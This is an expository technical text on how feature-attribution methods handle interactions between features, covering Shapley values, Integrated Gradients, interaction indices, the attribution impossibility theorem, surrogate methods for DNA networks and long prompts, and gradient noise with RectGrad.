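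The Taylor definition needs a correction for ReLU networks, which are made of linear pieces. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so all interactions come from the kinks where the pieces meet. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing second derivatives, without retraining the network. The mixed difference needs no derivatives and works for any function.

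### AND, average and OR

Three simple functions all output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), but they combine their features differently:

| Function | Output without x₂ | Mixed difference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| OR: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

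OR, the earlier example of saturation, has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature on the first half of the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second half. For AND, the slope is 0 and then 1, and for the average it is 0.5 throughout. The mean slope along the line is 0.5 for all three functions, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5 in every case.

Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the two features play the same role, so any complete method that treats them alike must give each a score of 0.5. A different path or a better approximation would not help. Removing a feature halves the output only for the average, so a reader who interprets a score of 0.5 that way would be wrong about the other two functions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between features.

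The gradient distinguishes the three functions here only because their slopes differ at (1, 1). The function min(1, max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5)) is another version of AND, with the same outputs as the first whenever each feature is 0 or 1. It is flat at (1, 1), so its gradient there is (0, 0), the same as for OR. Occluding one feature at a time gives each feature a score of 1 for both versions of AND. For OR, it gives each feature a score of 0, as it would for a function that ignored both features.

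Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise. Its output is 0 both at (1, 1) and at the reference, (0, 0). Complete scores add up to the difference between these outputs, so they must sum to 0. A method that treats the features alike therefore gives each a score of 0, although removing either one would change the output to 1. Janizek and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, applied to a network that computed exclusive-or, gave the same scores to an input with both features and an input with neither.

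### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all others take reference values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the effect of adding i to S. The score is therefore the average effect of adding i over all orders. For AND, whichever feature comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature's score is 0.5. For OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each score is again 0.5.

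Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, work out what different methods do with joint effects. They split the difference f(x) − f(x′) into an effect that each feature has by itself and a joint effect J(S) for every group S of two or more features:

J(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For two features, J is the mixed difference. Shapley values divide J(S) equally among the features in the group S, so each feature's share is J(S)/|S|. Each feature's own effect is 0 for AND, 0.5 for the average and 1 for OR, and the joint effects are 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Adding half the joint effect to each feature's own effect gives a score of 0.5 in all three cases. For exclusive-or, each feature's own effect is 1 and the joint effect is −2, so both scores are 0.

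To illustrate the differences between methods, Deng and colleagues use a network that recognises study rooms by computing 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three are present, the output is 5, of which 2 is a joint effect of the three objects.

| Method | Treatment of the joint effect | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
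| First-order estimate at the reference | Ignores it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Occlusion of one feature | Gives all of it to every member | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Shapley values | Divides it equally | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Divides it by exponent | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

Some methods therefore ignore joint effects, and others spread them over the features involved. None of them reports a joint effect separately.

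Integrated Gradients splits each term of the function among its features in proportion to their exponents. In the study-room example, the exponents are all 1, so the scores match the Shapley values. But for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2.

Gradient × input scores can include joint effects, although Deng and colleagues class the method as one that ignores them because it treats the network as linear. The derivative for "book" at the input is 3 + 2·desk·lamp = 5, so gradient × input gives 5 for "book" and 2 each for "desk" and "lamp", the same as occlusion. All three scores include the joint effect, which is counted three times because the method omits the higher-order terms that would correct this.

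Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a fair division. A feature's own effect should go entirely to that feature, a joint effect should go only to the features that take part in it, and the shares should add up to the whole effect. They find that Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfy all three. But a fair division can still hide interactions, since the identical scores for AND, the average and OR also satisfy all three principles.

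According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), the Shapley residual measures how much a set of Shapley values leaves out, but calculating it exactly for language models requires too much computation. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) instead extends the list of scores step by step, first to pairs of features and then to larger groups. Pairs are not always enough: in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that standard pairwise scores are either zero or misleading for a model with three features that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present.

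### What local additivity means

Sarpong and Commey describe methods of this kind as local, meaning that the scores explain the prediction for one input, and additive, meaning that the scores divide f(x) − f(x′) into one contribution per feature. Only the full list of scores has to add up to that difference. The scores of two features need not add up to the effect of removing both, unless the function is a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

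You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure this failure by adding every possible subset of the features to an empty input. For each subset, the error is the gap between the true change in the output and the sum of the subset's scores. With two features and scores a and b, the total error cannot be smaller than the mixed difference:

|f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) − a| + |f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) − b| + |f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) − a − b| ≥ |f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)|

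Subtracting the first two differences from the third cancels a and b, so the total error is at least 1 for AND and OR and at least 2 for exclusive-or, whatever scores a method chooses.

You et al. studied networks that predict by adding up one contribution per feature. They proved a lower bound on the total error for functions such as the sum of two products that share some features, and found that this bound grew exponentially with the number of features. Scores for groups of features can reduce the error to zero, but only if someone first finds groups that match the products in the function.

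### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies even to functions without interactions. It concerns what a user can infer from a feature's score about the network's behaviour when that feature changes. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. If the function is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score that its own part would get alone.
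- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any chosen behaviour near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

The feature must also vary continuously, and some reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes in question.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly, and decides using a rule based only on the scores. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models in which the output rises, and q the same for models in which it falls. Then p + q ≤ 1. A coin toss, which ignores the map, reaches this limit with p = q = 0.5. The same bound holds for any other pair of behaviours. No rule is therefore guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, although a rule may do better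 on some networks.

The proof constructs different models with the same score. For a single feature with value x = 1 and reference x′ = 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Consider three functions that all equal 1 at x = 1. Between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2, one rises, one is flat and one falls. Between x = 0 and x = 0.8, each follows a straight line from a shared starting value. If that value is 1, all three functions get a score of 0, and if it is −4, they all get a score of 5. We can't tell from either score whether the function is rising, flat or falling at x = 1.

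To handle more features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up such functions, one per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its score. The models in the proof therefore have no interactions between features. Attribution is still difficult because one number has to summarise the function's behaviour both near the input and far from it.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the usual, interventional version of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the observational version but do not prove it. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for nearby inputs), because they are not complete. It does not directly apply to DeepLIFT either, because DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its function. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as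 proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what users can conclude from their scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings of correlated features.

### Do stronger assumptions or direct queries help?

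Training may never produce the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to a tenth of a feature's range, they used the maps to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but were also close to guessing on images.

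The failures are therefore not limited to artificial functions. But they arise partly because the tests didn't match what the methods measure. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with references that may be far from it, while the tests concerned small changes to the input.

Another reply is to assume more about the function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines which assumptions are enough to make an explanation informative. An explanation is informative in this sense if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the explained prediction alone leaves possible. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient is uninformative, because a tiny wiggle at the input can give the function any gradient there without changing its predictions at any finite set of other points. The gradient is still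 uninformative if we limit only how steep the function can be, but it becomes informative if we also limit how fast the gradient can change.

SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and becomes informative when their depth is limited. It is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although these functions have no interactions and SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

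Stronger assumptions can therefore work, but they are hard to meet. A ReLU network violates the limit on how fast the gradient can change, because its gradient jumps at every kink. An explanation also counts as "informative" even if it restricts the predictions only in a tiny region around the input. For trees of depth K, the proof compares predictions at more than 2^K points, which is over a million for a depth of 20.

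A more dependable way to learn what happens when a feature changes is to change it and query the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the function's slope has a known limit. If that limit is 1 and the feature can change by 5%, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output with five queries. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

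The number of queries rises so quickly because the features may matter only in combination. In a DNA sequence of 200 letters, there are 600 ways to change one letter, 179,100 ways to change two and about 35 million ways to change three. The theorem does not apply to direct queries, but the user has to know which combinations to test.

### Why a DNA motif is an interaction

The letters of a motif matter in combination. A convolutional network can detect the motif TGCATG with a unit that counts matching letters and outputs max(0, count − 5), which is 1 if all six letters match and 0 otherwise. This is the AND function with six inputs instead of two.

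Suppose this unit adds 3 to the logit for GATTGCATGCCA. Shapley values then give each of the six motif letters a score of 0.5, as do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference. But removing any one of these letters would lower the logit by the full 3, and so would removing all six. Across the 63 ways to remove one or more motif letters, the sum of the removed letters' scores differs from the true effect by 1.5 on average. Even the best possible set of six scores would be wrong by 0.9 on average.

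Dividing the effect among the letters also makes the motif harder to see. If the C at position 11 raised the logit by 0.6 regardless of the other letters, it would have the highest score on the map, although the whole motif contributes five times as much. A twelve-letter motif with the same total effect would get only 0.25 per letter, so longer motifs stand out less from any noise in the map.

In silico mutagenesis has the opposite problem. Changing any one of the six motif letters lowers the logit by 3, so the motif is easy to see, but the six effects add up to 18, even though losing the whole motif lowers the logit by only 3. If the sequence contained a second copy, saturation could also hide the motif completely. Real motifs are usually less strict than this example, because some letters can change with little effect, but each letter's score still depends on the others.

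Koo and Ploenzke write that attribution methods in genomics find only the independent contributions of single letters in a given sequence. To measure a whole motif, they use global importance analysis, which takes the difference between two averages:

effect of the motif = E[prediction with the motif at position i] − E[prediction]

Both averages run over many synthetic sequences with random letters at the other positions. In the example, the result would be about 3, because few random sequences contain the motif by chance.

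The same calculation can show how copies of a motif combine. For RBFOX1, the protein that recognises this motif, the ResidualBind network roughly added up the effects of the copies when different numbers of them were inserted into synthetic sequences. But varying the distance between two copies revealed an interaction in the network's predictions, consistent with two proteins getting in each other's way.

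## Measuring interactions directly

One way to find out whether two letters of a DNA sequence interact in a network is to change both. Double mutagenesis runs the network on every single mutant and every double mutant of one sequence, and scores each pair of mutations by its mixed difference:

interaction = change from both together − (change from the first alone + change from the second alone)

In the earlier example, the intact motif TGCATG adds 3 to the logit. Changing two of its letters lowers the logit by 3, the same as changing either one alone. The two single effects sum to −6, so the interaction is −3 − (−6) = 3. It is positive because the second mutation does no further damage once the first has destroyed the motif.

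The number of double mutants grows with the square of the sequence length. A 200-letter sequence has 600 single mutants but 179,100 double mutants, nine for each of its 19,900 pairs of positions. At 1,000 predictions a second, testing all the double mutants would take three minutes for one sequence and about two days for a thousand.

Double mutagenesis can also miss interactions when a sequence contains spare copies of a motif. If either of two copies is enough, only pairs with one mutation in each copy affect the output. If any one of three copies is enough, no pair of mutations affects the output, so every score is zero.

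### How one feature changes another's score

*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which need far fewer runs. The method computes an attribution map for the original sequence, changes one letter (the source), and computes a second map. Any other letter's interaction with the source is its score in the first map minus its score in the second. Each mutation gives the source's interactions with all other letters at once, so a 200-letter sequence takes 601 maps instead of 179,100 predictions. For whole motifs, the method replaces the source motif with average letter frequencies and adds up the score changes across the target motif.

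Greenside and colleagues tested this on 60,000 random 200-letter sequences with planted motifs. A third contained the motif for the protein ELF1, a third the motif for SIX5, and a third both. They also planted motifs for two other proteins at random as decoys. The network identified the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5 motifs with 100% accuracy on sequences held out from training. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had high interaction scores, whether the maps came from DeepLIFT or from gradients. In a network trained on real binding data, the motifs for GATA1 and TAL1 interacted most strongly when they were less than 20 letters apart, but some strong interactions spanned about 70 letters. Earlier laboratory data had shown that mutations in GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away.

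Interaction scores have the same faults as the attribution method used to compute them. In the six-letter motif detector, 3 · max(0, count − 5), changing one letter reduces the DeepLIFT scores of the other five from 0.5 to 0, so each interaction is 0.5. With gradient × input, the same change reduces their scores from 3 to 0, so each interaction is 3. Greenside and colleagues recommend comparing several attribution methods and using interaction scores only for inputs the network predicts correctly.

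Changing one letter to another is easy in DNA, but many inputs are continuous. Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, handles these by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. The attribution of feature i is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it among all the features. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

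The Integrated Hessians scores for all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′). Averaging along the path also helps with saturation. In a network that computed exclusive-or, the second derivatives were zero at the inputs themselves, but Integrated Hessians detected the negative interaction between the two features.

The calculation replaces a network's ReLUs with a smooth approximation. The closer the approximation is to the original network, the more integration steps the calculation can require.

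A more basic problem is that part of the interaction ends up in the scores for single features. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show this with f = x₁ + x₁x₂². At (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), the output is 2, with 1 from x₁ by itself and 1 from the interaction. Integrated Hessians gives the two cross terms 2/9 each, so only 4/9 of the interaction appears as an interaction. Another 4/9 goes to x₂ alone, although x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 0, and the remaining 1/9 goes to x₁ alone.

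Their alternative, meta-attribution, keeps feature i in place while adding the other features in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the attribution of i. Deep Feature Interaction Maps are similar but measure the change in only one context, the full sequence. When applied to Integrated Gradients, meta-attribution gives the right individual effects, 1 and 0, and splits the interaction into 1/3 and 2/3. But it doesn't correct errors in the underlying attribution method. When applied to gradient × input, it gives interaction terms of 1 and 2, which add up to three times the true interaction.

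### Averaging over contexts

Because an interaction can depend on which other features are present, Shapley interaction indices average the mixed difference over all possible contexts. If Δ(T) is the mixed difference for features i and j when the features in a set T are also present, and d is the number of features, the standard index is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · Δ(T), summed over all sets T that contain neither i nor j

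The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight instead. There are several indices because the requirements that single out the Shapley value for individual features no longer give a unique answer for groups. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap*, each index adds a different requirement or drops one. The standard index drops completeness. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps it by assigning the effects of larger groups to the largest groups it reports. Faith-Shap also keeps completeness, and uses the scores whose sums best match the network's output across all subsets of features.

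The disagreements can be large. In the table, each method scores the six-letter motif detector, with removed letters set to zero:

| Method | Each letter | Each pair | Sum over 6 letters and 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one or two letters from the full motif | 3 | 3 | 63 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.12 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
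| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −0.57 | 0.43 | 3 |

Faith-Shap gives the letters negative scores, although no letter lowers the output. These scores are coefficients of a curve fitted to a function that stays at 0 until six letters are present, so they have no meaning individually. All six methods correctly find positive interactions, but a score of 0.2 or 0.6 means little unless the reader knows which index produced it.

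An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d subsets of d features, which is 4,096 subsets for twelve letters and about 10^60 for 200. Even sampling can be slow. Janizek and colleagues estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, using only 200 samples.

### Long prompts

Long prompts for language models have the same problem, where the features are words or sentences. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive because of "never" and "fails" together. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that methods that give each word one score marked both words as positive, while their method identified the pair.

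SPEX hides different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the model around this one input. The surrogate has the form

f(S) ≈ Σ_T (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) F(T)

where S is the set of hidden words and F(T) is the coefficient for a group of words T. Each term changes sign whenever one more word from its group is hidden. The full sum has 2^n terms for n words, but SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large.

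SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every group of words. It chooses masks that add the coefficients together in bundles, most of which should contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on the words in its group. An algorithm for correcting errors in transmitted messages then identifies the group from this pattern. For 100 words and groups of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, although there are about 75 million groups of exactly five words. It can handle about 1,000 features.

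In one case, a question came with 128 sentences of text, and the three sentences SPEX ranked as the most important group of three were the ones human annotators had marked as necessary. In another, GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time on a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found a negative interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. SPEX can fail if many small interactions drive the output instead of a few large ones.

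Twenty thousand runs is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number by a factor of about ten. It relies on the observation that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups with one word fewer usually do too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of those smaller groups. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a series of small trees to predict the model's output from the set of hidden words, then reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

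This nesting can appear even when the smaller groups have no effect by themselves. The motif detector responds only to all six letters together, but in this representation all 64 subsets of the letters have coefficients of the same size, 3/64. Any function that responds only to several features together will produce the same nesting. ProxySPEX can use the nesting either way, but it performs worse on functions with a few large coefficients that are not nested.

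A surrogate's interactions may also differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which computes the interactions of a tree-based surrogate exactly and can then correct them by estimating the interactions in the surrogate's errors. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the earlier KernelSHAP-IQ. The correction does not always help, because its random error grows with the number of features and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more, the number of model runs should be well above n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest group. For groups of up to three words in a 200-word text, n^(k−1) is 40,000.

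### Fitting a surrogate to a DNA network

SQUID applies the surrogate approach to DNA, with a form borrowed from laboratory experiments that measure thousands of mutants at once. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. SQUID produces 100,000 variants of a sequence of interest by changing each letter with a probability of 10%, so each variant of a 200-letter sequence has about 20 mutations. The network predicts the activity of every variant, and SQUID fits a surrogate to these predictions.

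The surrogate first computes a hidden score φ, which in the additive version is a constant plus one contribution per letter:

φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(l, c) · x(l, c)

Here x(l, c) is the one-hot entry for letter c at position l. The pairwise version adds a contribution θ(l, c, l′, c′) for every pair of letters at different positions. A learned curve g turns φ into a prediction, y ≈ g(φ), and a noise model describes how the network's predictions scatter around the curve. SQUID fits θ, g and the noise model jointly. The contributions θ form the map, and g describes an overall nonlinearity such as saturation.

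The curve matters at binding sites for the protein AP-1, which recognises the seven letters TGAGTCA. In ResidualBind-32, a network that predicts which DNA is accessible in human cells, nearly any two mutations in this site reduced the prediction to about background level. A linear surrogate would subtract the two effects separately and predict too low a value. On variants of one sequence that were not used for fitting, the linear surrogate's predictions had a squared correlation (R²) of 0.584 with the network's, compared with 0.862 for SQUID's. The curve improved the fit significantly across 50 sequences.

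Seitz and colleagues then fitted pairwise surrogates to 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites each. Mutations within one site interacted positively, since one mutation is enough to stop binding. Mutations in different sites interacted negatively, since each site can partly replace the other. Pairwise surrogates predicted the network's output better than additive ones, with or without the curve, probably because one curve over an additive score can't easily describe both letters that need each other and sites that can replace each other.

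The main limitation is the amount of computation required. For a sequence of 200 letters, the pairwise surrogate has 318,400 pair parameters, more than three for every variant. Fitting it became difficult above about 100 letters. The additive surrogate works for longer sequences, but SQUID still has to run the network on many variants of each one, so Seitz and colleagues suggest using it to study selected sequences closely rather than whole genomes.

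### One curve can look like many interactions

Suppose a sequence has three binding sites, each site adds 1 to φ, and the output is 2^φ. With all three sites, the output is 8. Removing one site reduces it to 4 and removing two reduces it to 2:

interaction = 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 2

The same calculation gives an interaction of 2 for every pair of sites. With 20 such sites, one curve would produce 190 pairwise interactions. On a logarithmic scale, each site subtracts 1 regardless of which other sites are present, so all the interactions disappear.

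Seitz and colleagues found this in a real sequence with three possible AP-1 sites. A pairwise surrogate without the curve gave positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites. In the network, losing one site removed most of the activity, so losing another had little further effect, and this surrogate's pair parameters fitted that flattening. When the surrogate included the curve, some pairs of sites interacted positively and others negatively.

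Double mutagenesis and the Shapley indices have the same problem because they have no curve to absorb an overall nonlinearity. Their scores still describe the output correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from 190 nonzero scores that the network had learned 190 separate rules about pairs of sites.

A curve can also account for interactions that a biologist would want to see. The motif detector 3 · max(0, count − 5) is a curve applied to a sum of single letters, so SQUID's additive version can describe a strict six-letter motif without pair parameters. A reader who looks only at the letter scores would then miss that the letters depend on each other.

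### Whole patterns in random sequences

Global importance analysis, introduced earlier for single motifs, avoids choosing among thousands of letter pairs by testing whole patterns. To measure how two motifs A and B interact at a distance s, a researcher can insert both, either one or neither into many random sequences and average the predictions:

interaction at distance s = E[A and B] − E[A] − E[B] + E[neither]

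Repeating this for different distances shows how the interaction depends on spacing, as in the RBFOX1 experiment described earlier.

Koo and Ploenzke also describe experiments with BPNet, a network that predicts where four proteins bind in mouse stem cells. A Nanog motif had a much stronger effect when another Nanog motif was nearby, and the interaction between Nanog and Sox2 depended on which protein's binding was measured. Nanog motifs also showed a period of 10.5 letters, the length of one turn of the DNA helix. Seitz and colleagues later combined this approach with SQUID. They placed Nanog and Sox2 sites 0 to 32 letters apart in random DNA, and the strength of the interaction rose and fell with the turns of the helix.

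The random sequences are also the method's weak point. Real DNA contains dependencies that random letters lack, and a network's predictions may be erratic on inputs unlike its training data, so an interaction measured in random sequences may have no effect in real ones. Koo and Ploenzke suggest inserting the motifs into real sequences that have been shuffled while preserving the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters, or into real sequences that lack the activity being studied. A result would be more credible if it held across several kinds of background.

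Other methods also use inputs that differ from real data, to different degrees. A double mutant differs from a real sequence by two letters and a SQUID variant by about 10% of its letters, while SPEX produces sentences with many words missing.

Averages can hide interactions too. If a motif raises the output by 2 in half the backgrounds and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The researcher also needs to know which patterns to test, so Koo and Ploenzke recommend using attribution maps to find candidates first. They add that the averages will reflect any noise the network has memorised.

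### Is a more consistent map more faithful?

Seitz and colleagues judged SQUID partly by its consistency. They took 50 genomic sequences with the same AP-1 site, computed a map for each, and measured how far each map was from the average. SQUID's maps varied less than those from gradients, in silico mutagenesis or linear surrogates, and gave lower scores to the letters around the site. Across three networks and several other proteins, SQUID's maps were also generally more consistent than those from the methods the networks' developers had used.

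Consistency alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every sequence would be perfectly consistent but useless. The same site may also work differently in different places, for example because another protein binds next to it. Seitz and colleagues accept that some of the variation was probably biological.

They therefore also compared the maps with laboratory measurements of nearly every single-letter mutation in 15 regulatory sequences linked to disease. The table gives the average correlation with the measured effects for three networks that predict accessible DNA:

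| Network | Gradient | In silico mutagenesis | Linear surrogate | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

SQUID's scores agreed best with the laboratory measurements for all three networks. In silico mutagenesis gives exactly what the network predicts for each single mutation, so no other method can describe the network's response to those mutations more accurately. SQUID's scores can differ because they describe the network's average behaviour over many variants. Their better correlation with the measurements therefore suggests that averaging removed errors in the network's predictions.

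SQUID is therefore better for predicting how a mutation affects a cell, while in silico mutagenesis is better for checking how the network responds to that mutation. The relevant evidence for SQUID's faithfulness to the network over the wider region is its fit to held-out variants. Even in the AP-1 example, where R² is 0.862, SQUID leaves about 14% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained.

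## Irregular gradients and smoothing

SQUID averages a network's behaviour over many variants of a sequence. A gradient describes the behaviour at one input only, and it can be a poor guide even to inputs very close by. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

which combines a steady trend with a small, fast ripple. Its value never differs from x by more than 0.01. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a full cycle whenever x changes by about 0.006. The slope is negative at 47% of all points, although the function rises overall.

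If x is a pixel with values from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image allows is 1/255, or about 0.004. Based on the slope of 11 at x = 0, this change should raise the output by 0.043, but the output falls by 0.003. The derivative is exact, but it describes changes too small for any such image to contain, so the score is method noise. A ripple ten times as wide and ten times as high would have equally erratic slopes, but it would affect the output on real images, so the scores would be representation noise.

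### Slopes that jump

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) points out that backpropagation cannot estimate the gradient in a neighbouring region without computing it there.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied these jumps in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

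Gradients are called shattered when they are almost uncorrelated between different inputs. A gradient is a sum over the routes through active units. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and two inputs both activate a quarter of them. Of the routes active for one input, the share also active for the other halves with each layer, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L. For 24 layers, that is about one in 17 million. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L if the network also uses batch normalisation to rescale its activations. The predicted correlation is then still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

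This is only indirect evidence about attribution maps. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Two nearly identical images also share far more than a quarter of their active units.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gave a trained image network a series of images along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. The copy looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in the series correctly. But the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

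### Irrelevant features and RectGrad

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody had rigorously tested whether jumps in the gradient cause the visible noise. They proposed instead that the noise arises because irrelevant features also activate ReLU units, which lets the gradient flow back to those features.

To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the top-left 10 × 10 pixels of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the same patch of random noise. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps had nonzero scores on the patch. They conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful. The patch is useless for classifying the training images because it is the same in all of them, but the network may still be sensitive to changes in it. Training did not penalize this sensitivity,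 and the map may describe it correctly.

In a second test, they switched off parts of the network's internal feature maps for 100 images. Switching off the parts that covered the object reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off the background did. But the network seemed to pass on background features about as readily as object features. They judged this by looking at the feature maps and did not measure it.

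Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Normally the gradient R passes through a ReLU unit if the unit's activation a is positive. RectGrad lets it pass only if

a · R > τ

where the threshold τ is a high percentile of these products within the layer. Suppose four units have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and receive gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. The ordinary rule blocks only the inactive unit, so the −100 dominates. If the threshold lets one unit through, RectGrad keeps only the unit with the product of 20. It therefore discards strong evidence against the class, and a reader of the map would not know that this evidence existed.

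Kim and colleagues compared methods by removing pixels from all the CIFAR-10 images and training new networks on what was left. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly when its top pixels disappear and slowly when its bottom pixels do. In both columns, lower is better:

| Method | Removing top pixels: accuracy kept | Removing bottom pixels: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.556 | 0.444 |
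| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

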